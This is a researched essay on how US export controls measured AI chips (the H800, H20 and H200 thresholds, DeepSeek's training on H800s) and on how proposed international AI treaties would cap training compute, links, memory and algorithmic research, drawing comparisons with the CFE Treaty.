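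Density was meant to stop manufacturers from dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones, which a US official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called "chiplet workarounds". An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and therefore a density of about 19. If a manufacturer divided it into four equal chips, each would score about 3,950, below 4,800, but would still have a density of about 19 and need a licence. The manufacturer would have to divide the H100 into ten chips to get each below 1,600, and the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

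The Bureau created a second tier for chips just below these limits. A seller had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. This tier covered data-centre chips with a score of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and those with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors, lists the A800 and H800 among the chips the new rule covered. It also lists the RTX 4090, a graphics card for games. That card has no NVLink, the fast connection Nvidia uses between its data-centre chips, so the link threshold had exempted it.

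Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, 1.3% below where the notification tier began. If its area is the same as the H100's, its density is about 2.9, also below the relevant limit of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence or a notification.

The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. Computing speed is for 16-bit operations.

| Chip | Computing speed, trillion operations a second | Score | Link speed, GB a second | Memory bandwidth, TB a second | First restricted by |
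|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | October 2022 rule |
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 licence requirement |

Nvidia reduced only the properties that the export rule measured at the time. The H800 kept the H100's full computing speed but had slower links between chips. After the Bureau stopped measuring link speed, Nvidia made the H20 with the H100's full link speed but far less computing speed. The H20's fast memory suited it to generating text.

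The rule still limited the H20's usefulness, because the chip's low computing speed made training more expensive. But the low speed restricted inference much less, and the H20 sold well. In early 2024 Nvidia expected China to provide a mid-single-digit percentage of its data-centre revenue, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, the H20 alone brought in $4.6 billion, or about 12% of the data-centre revenue that Nvidia (2025) reported.

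### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed information about training on chips with slowed links. According to its December 2024 technical report, it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to running every chip for about 57 days. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers the final training run but not earlier research and experiments.

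V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The "experts" are sections of the model spread over many servers, so the chips must constantly send data to one another. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the burden in several ways:

- They let each token go to experts on no more than four servers.
- They scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit.
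- They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication.
- They avoided tensor parallelism, a common method of splitting each calculation across several chips, because it needs very fast links.

In a later paper, the engineers explained that they avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's slower NVLink, so the 2022 rule did hinder them. But it had slowed only the connections between chips in the same server. DeepSeek connected its servers with InfiniBand, a network technology, at 400 gigabits a second per chip, which was also typical of H100 clusters.

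A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B suggests that the remaining slowdown was small. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.8 million hours on H100s, which is also 1.2 × 10¹⁸ per chip-hour.

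DeepSeek thus got about as much work from each H800 as Meta got from each H100. The comparison makes the H800 look somewhat better than it is. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, while DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips can process twice as fast. Meta also had to coordinate about 16,000 chips, and larger groups are harder to keep busy.

By the same figures, Meta used about 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek, and its model took about 11 times as many operations to train. So DeepSeek used fewer chip-hours mainly because it chose a model that needed less computation, an improvement that no export threshold measured.

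Many commentators took V3, and the reasoning model R1 that DeepSeek built on it, as proof that the controls had failed. Dario Amodei, who supported stricter controls and is chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, disagreed in a January 2025 essay. He argued that V3's low cost roughly followed the existing trend towards cheaper training, and that companies would spend the savings on training better models, so the number of chips would matter as much as before.

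The total number of chips DeepSeek owned is also disputed. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. If so, the final training run for V3 used only about 4% of them, leaving the rest available for experiments and for serving users. DeepSeek's technical report gives the hardware used for that run but not the company's total stock.

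DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave some support to Amodei's side in a 2024 interview, when he said that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He had an interest in presenting the company as resourceful, but no obvious interest in exaggerating how well American policy worked.

The evidence that DeepSeek engineered around the link limit is strong, because the company documented its methods and the work done per chip-hour supports its account. This does not show that DeepSeek could do without large numbers of chips. It used fast chips that the 2022 rule had left on sale for a year, and the 2023 rule did not remove those already in China.

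### Memory becomes a criterion

The Bureau first restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. This memory consists of stacks of chips mounted beside a processor to feed it data quickly. The rule applied to stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. The Bureau wanted to make it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips.

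However, the rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese companies could no longer freely buy memory stacks on their own, but they could still buy an H20 with the same kind of memory inside.

The US government closed this gap on 9 April 2025, when it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 now required a licence. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth became a criterion again 18 months after the Bureau had dropped it, and memory bandwidth could now bring a processor under the controls. The government said it was concerned that Chinese supercomputers might use the chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use.

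The restriction was short-lived, even though the H20's specifications did not change. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from such sales, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*.

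### The country caps of January 2025

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration tried something closer to a ceiling, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies had no cap. China and other countries under an American arms embargo still could not buy the most powerful chips. Most other countries could each import a limited amount of computing capacity through 2027.

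The rule limited each of these countries to a total processing performance of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 per chip. It allowed more for approved data-centre operators, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count toward the limit.

This was similar to the points ceiling that the CFE negotiators could have used for tanks, since a more powerful chip used up more of the allowance. But the score measured only computing speed, so an H200, despite its faster memory, used up no more of the allowance than an H100.

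Chips below the licence threshold did not count towards the allowance, so a country could have imported 50,000 H100s and then added any number of H20s. About 334,000 H20s would have had a combined score of 790 million, as much as the whole allowance.

The gap was probably less serious for training than these totals suggest, because a buyer would need a lot of electricity and networking to use so many slow chips together. It mattered more for inference, which can run on many small groups of chips.

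The caps were never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule two days later. The caps are therefore evidence of how a government chose to measure AI capacity, but not of whether importers would have bought large numbers of uncounted chips.

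### The 2026 rules

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The Bureau would now review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. It would still presume denial for chips at or above either limit.

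For the first time, a published rule set separate numerical limits on a processor's computing speed and its memory bandwidth. The limits fitted two existing chips, both named in the rule. The H200 scores about 15,800 for computing speed and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000 GB a second.

The rule measured more properties than earlier rules did, but it allowed much more capable chips. An H200 has more than six times the computing speed of the H20, the same link speed and 20% more memory bandwidth. The government had restricted the H20 because of its links and memory, and nine months later China could apply for the H200, which matched or beat it on every measure in the table.

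Applicants had to state a chip's link speed and the capacity of the memory packaged with it, and an independent American laboratory had to check samples from every shipment, but neither figure could disqualify a chip. The definition of memory bandwidth excluded traffic to memory that a chip reached through its links, provided that traffic counted towards link speed. In theory, a designer could have routed memory traffic through the links so that it counted towards link speed, which had no limit, instead of memory bandwidth, which did.

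Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) explains that the Bureau's new policy covered only chips on sale in the United States as of 13 January 2026. So Nvidia could not design another chip for China to fit just under the limits, as it had done with the H800 and H20.

The rule also limited quantity. For each chip model, the total processing performance shipped to China could not exceed half of the total shipped to American customers since the model went on sale. This was in effect a limit on the number of chips, with at most one shipped to China for every two shipped to American customers. The allowance grew as American companies bought more.

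### China sets its own limit

By late 2026, China was restricting imports of the H200 more tightly than the United States was restricting its export to China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, with an allowance understood to be up to 100,000 chips each. China let in the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

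Beijing wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that in November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each. The number in storage was 12 times the number of H100s that most countries could have imported under the abandoned caps.

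Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

Chinese companies could also use chips that never entered China. In 2023 the Bureau noted reports that they were running data centres abroad through foreign subsidiaries. Others rented capacity from foreign companies. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes one supplier, Megaspeed, as a Singapore-based firm that serves Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A limit on chips shipped to a country does not cover this use, however well the rules measure each chip.

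On 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued an interim rule on remote access. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and sellers face additional licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang reported that the rule took effect immediately, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says it took effect on 19 November. The rule is too recent for there to be evidence of how much Chinese use of foreign data centres it will prevent.

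## Can an AI cap cover what the CFE Treaty left out?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that covers links, memory and algorithms as well as chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published it in November 2025. They define artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it, though the researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will.

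A limit on training compute would not cover force multipliers on its own. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under such a limit.

### What the draft treaty counts

The draft caps a single training run at 10²⁴ operations. A developer who wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to show inspectors the training code and data, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Unlike the CFE Treaty, the draft sets no ceiling on how much hardware each side may own, although it would let the United States and China jointly limit yearly chip production.

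A lower limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not stop people from using downloaded copies, but Scher and colleagues thought governments could prevent large modifications to them.

A cap on operations deals with faster links and memory better than a cap on chips does, at least for training. They let a chip do more operations in a day, but every operation still counts toward the cap. At the speed the draft assumes for 8-bit arithmetic, a developer with 1,000 well-connected H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and one with slower links would take longer. The cap doesn't account for better algorithms, which get more out of the same number of operations.

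To enforce the cap, inspectors would have to know where the chips were, so owners would have to keep any "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility and accept monitoring there. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 GB. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or have links between their servers that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so the rule should not affect ordinary users.

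Scher and colleagues consider computing speed the most important property of a chip, but they added the memory limit to prevent illicit training across several groups of chips. The memory limit would also affect the H20, which has low computing speed and a large memory. Under the capacity limit alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s without monitoring. The memory limit would reduce this to 13, because each H20 has 96 GB of memory. It would allow nine H200s, which have 141 GB each.

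The memory limit applies to how much memory a chip has, not how fast the chip can read it. Another clause partly fills this gap. It allows the treaty's technical staff to restrict memory bandwidth, computing speed or the links between chips, so that a data centre could run existing models but not train new ones.

### Are the numbers right?

Using 8-bit numbers and running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Their owner could do small training runs without supervision, but would need an impractically long time to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of this size would be hard to find, and say the limit might have to fall from 16 to eight.

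The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for caution because nobody knows how much computation would produce dangerous capabilities. The institute would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure these only after training a model, when it may be too late. It therefore chose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek's R1. It calls even this limit a gamble that 10²⁴ operations would not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the treaty.

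A reader on the forum LessWrong told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that governments might find the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations too low, because the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. The reader suspected that politicians had chosen those thresholds because they were feasible. The institute agreed and said that its own analysis had concentrated on safety. The two laws only impose duties on developers, whereas the draft would ban training above its limit.

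Another reader thought that 10²⁰ operations might be enough to build superintelligence. One H100 could perform that many in just over a day. No government could realistically enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on one. If this guess is right, changing the draft's numbers would not make it work.

The right cluster size depends on the right training limit, for which there is little evidence. The draft is meant to prevent training runs much smaller than the largest of 2025, and 64 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in six months. If the aim were only to prevent runs as large as those of 2025, the limit of 16 chips would look too strict. Those runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s about 1,000 years and 64 H100s about 250.

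### Slow links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting interconnect. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside.

Their illustrative limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second is enough for a pod to answer users' questions in text. Training a large model jointly with other pods would need about 13 megabytes a second, roughly 100 times the limit, even with the 10,000-fold cut in communication that they thought possible. Under the limit, a joint training run that would normally take three months would take about 25 years.

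Each pod would have a network device with a physical switch that either limits its speed to 1 megabit a second or allows a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors could check the setting with cameras and random visits, without seeing the developer's code, data or model. This would avoid one obstacle to counting force multipliers under the CFE Treaty, which was that each side kept its electronics secret. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could have the equipment ready in less than two years and add it to existing data centres.

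A pod could still train a model by itself despite the slow links. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, 128 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days. Pods of this size would therefore be suitable only under a higher cap than the draft's, unless inspectors also check what each pod is doing.

Users who exchange text with a model would notice little if inspectors set the limits well. The limits would slow other uses more. Loading the 812 GB of Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 megabit a second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A one-megabyte picture would occupy a pod's outgoing link for eight seconds, and its other users could receive nothing in that time. Video would take longer. Operators might have to keep most pods for text and accept extra oversight of those that produced pictures or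 video.

The switch would also make fast links easy to restore. This would be useful if governments later decided that large training runs were safe, but a country that left the agreement could restore the links just as easily. The limit would need regular revision because new training methods may need less communication.

### Restricting research

The draft's most unusual clause is Article VIII, on algorithms. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training outside monitored facilities and on better AI chips. The treaty's staff would classify each kind of research as "controlled", meaning that governments must monitor it, or prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques on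 an approved list.

Scher and colleagues normally consider restrictions on research a bad idea, but they think that without them, AI would keep improving through better algorithms while the treaty limited computation. They worry about steady progress, and even more about sudden jumps that leave no time to adjust the limits. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. Barnett's finding that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of past innovations suggests that a limit of 16 chips would not be enough by itself to stop algorithmic progress.

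Krause thought it "virtually impossible" to limit what weapons researchers studied. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about AI because they think its research depends on few people, with about 5,000 researchers at the leading companies and perhaps only hundreds who are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers. The draft cites two precedents: American secrecy laws on nuclear weapons and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments.

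The precedents are only partly reassuring. Nuclear secrecy applied to a field that governments had largely created, whereas the draft estimates that millions of people already have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. It also acknowledges that small research groups with ordinary computers would be difficult to detect. The approved list does not cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting, although these can also make an old model more useful.

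### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement. Five would restrict the speed of links between chips, but only two would restrict computing speed or numerical precision. Only four specify a limit on training compute, and their thresholds for banning training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

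Inspectors would have to monitor known facilities, track new chips and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the monitoring and tracking could still work if the limits became much lower. In a monitored facility, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and repeat declared training runs, then consider the results together. If they were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off.

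New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest details. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. The draft treaty calls for monitoring chip production, including the manufacture of this memory, but leaves the methods to a later annex. The CFE Treaty did not provide for similar monitoring of munitions factories.

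Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Their figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the draft's limit is 16 H100s, 625 times smaller.

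The draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year of suspected sites in each country, but the United States and China must both approve each one. Either could therefore block a search of its own territory, much as states could refuse CFE inspectors access to undeclared areas.

### Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

If governments cannot stop progress in algorithms, they can lower the cap to compensate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends updating a compute threshold so that it still covers dangerous AI as such AI comes to require less computation. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to discuss such changes.

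Under the 2025 draft, the treaty's technical staff would measure progress by testing models from monitored training runs to see what a given amount of computation could now achieve. But those runs could use only approved techniques, so the tests would miss any better algorithm that a company or government kept to itself.

In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The countries would hold a full review every three years, or more often if AI changed too quickly. Requiring joint approval protects the treaty from pressure to weaken it, but if the two countries disagree, the old limit stays in place and becomes less strict every year.

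The table shows how far the draft's limits would have to fall in three years to keep AI capability constant, across the range of published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Assumed gain in efficiency | Training limit after three years | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 1.3 × 10²³ operations | 2 H100s |
| 3-fold a year | 3.7 × 10²² operations | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 6-fold a year | 4.6 × 10²¹ operations | 0.07 of an H100 |

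The choice of estimate changes the result 27-fold. In the last row, the ban would start below the level at which the draft currently requires monitoring, and the cluster limit would be lower than the capacity of one good gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is a main reason they want to restrict research instead of relying on a falling cap.

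Governments might also refuse to let inspectors measure how efficient their algorithms are. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that inspections can reassure a country only by revealing things about its rival that it could exploit. The problem is worse for algorithms than for tanks, because an inspector who understands a secret training method could take that knowledge home. The country with the better algorithms would have more to lose from inspections.

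Lower limits would also reduce the value of data centres that companies had already built. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than about most other subjects, and so to want a way out. Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with a notice period of four months based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre. The 2025 draft requires 12 months' notice, and a country that left would have to give up or disable its covered clusters.

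There would also be pressure to raise the cap. Under most proposals, governments would relax the limits once they can develop AI safely, and Finke suggests that a new organisation should set the conditions for this after a fixed period. Its members might therefore have to weigh safety progress that favours a higher cap against algorithmic progress that favours a lower one. Companies that wanted to train larger models would have a strong incentive to emphasise the safety research.

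Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that the United States would obey an agreement while China cheated, and that a slowdown would help China because it is behind. They want the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to chips without accepting any limits themselves. Their argument assumes that inspectors could not detect serious cheating, which is plausible for small clusters and secret research but less so for very large data centres.

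### How close is the parallel with the CFE Treaty?

Two of the works on AI agreements mention the CFE Treaty, but only for its inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the treaty's verification measures resembled those of nuclear treaties, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* names it as one of only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War that required verification. Neither discusses what the treaty's ceilings left out, so the comparison of ceilings that follows is an inference from the two histories.

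The main similarity is in the arithmetic. The number of targets that a force can destroy is a product of several factors, and the CFE Treaty capped only the number of platforms. What a developer gets out of training can be written in the same way:

Effective training compute = chips × operations per second at full speed × share of that speed achieved × training time × algorithmic efficiency

A cap on chips limits only the first factor. If a treaty halved a developer's chips while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the developer would make up the loss in less than eight months. The draft treaty's cap on operations is stronger because it limits the product of the first four factors and leaves only algorithms uncapped. A military equivalent would be a limit on how many shots each side could fire, which no army would respect in a war. But developers train models in peacetime,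 so a limit on use is at least conceivable.

Links and memory are also easier to control than many of the things the CFE Treaty left out. They are physical goods, and the most advanced memory comes from only three companies. Guided missiles were physical too, but many countries made them, and governments did not want foreign inspectors in their arms factories.

Algorithms fit the comparison least well. An army has to buy each guided missile, but a developer can copy an algorithm onto a million chips at almost no cost. Once someone publishes an algorithm, developers everywhere can use it, including those on the other side.

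Whether this undermines a cap depends on the cap's purpose. The CFE Treaty was meant to create a balance between two groups of states. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 AI chips, and a published algorithm triples what both can do with them. Neither gains on the other, so a treaty that aimed only at balance might survive. The draft AI treaty aims to stop everyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability, so it would fail if both sides approached that level together. An algorithm that one country kept secret could defeat either purpose.

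Chips also have many more civilian uses than tanks. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" verification to a general-purpose technology, in a passage that they say an AI model largely wrote. They note that a single model can draft both a legal document and a fraudulent email, with no change in the hardware for an inspector to see. This is a good objection to a treaty that bans particular uses, but a weaker one to a limit on training. Their own proposal for strict export controls also depends on governments being able to trace chips.

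An article on the defence website War on the Rocks calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways to think about what inspectors can see and what secrets they might learn, but verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. In 1990 both alliances wanted fewer tanks, whereas the United States and China have shown no comparable wish to limit AI training.

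AI also differs from guided weapons in that it may help to improve itself, since a capable model can help researchers find better algorithms. A treaty that stops new training but allows inference would let existing models do this work, and slow links between pods would hardly hinder them. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive monitoring.
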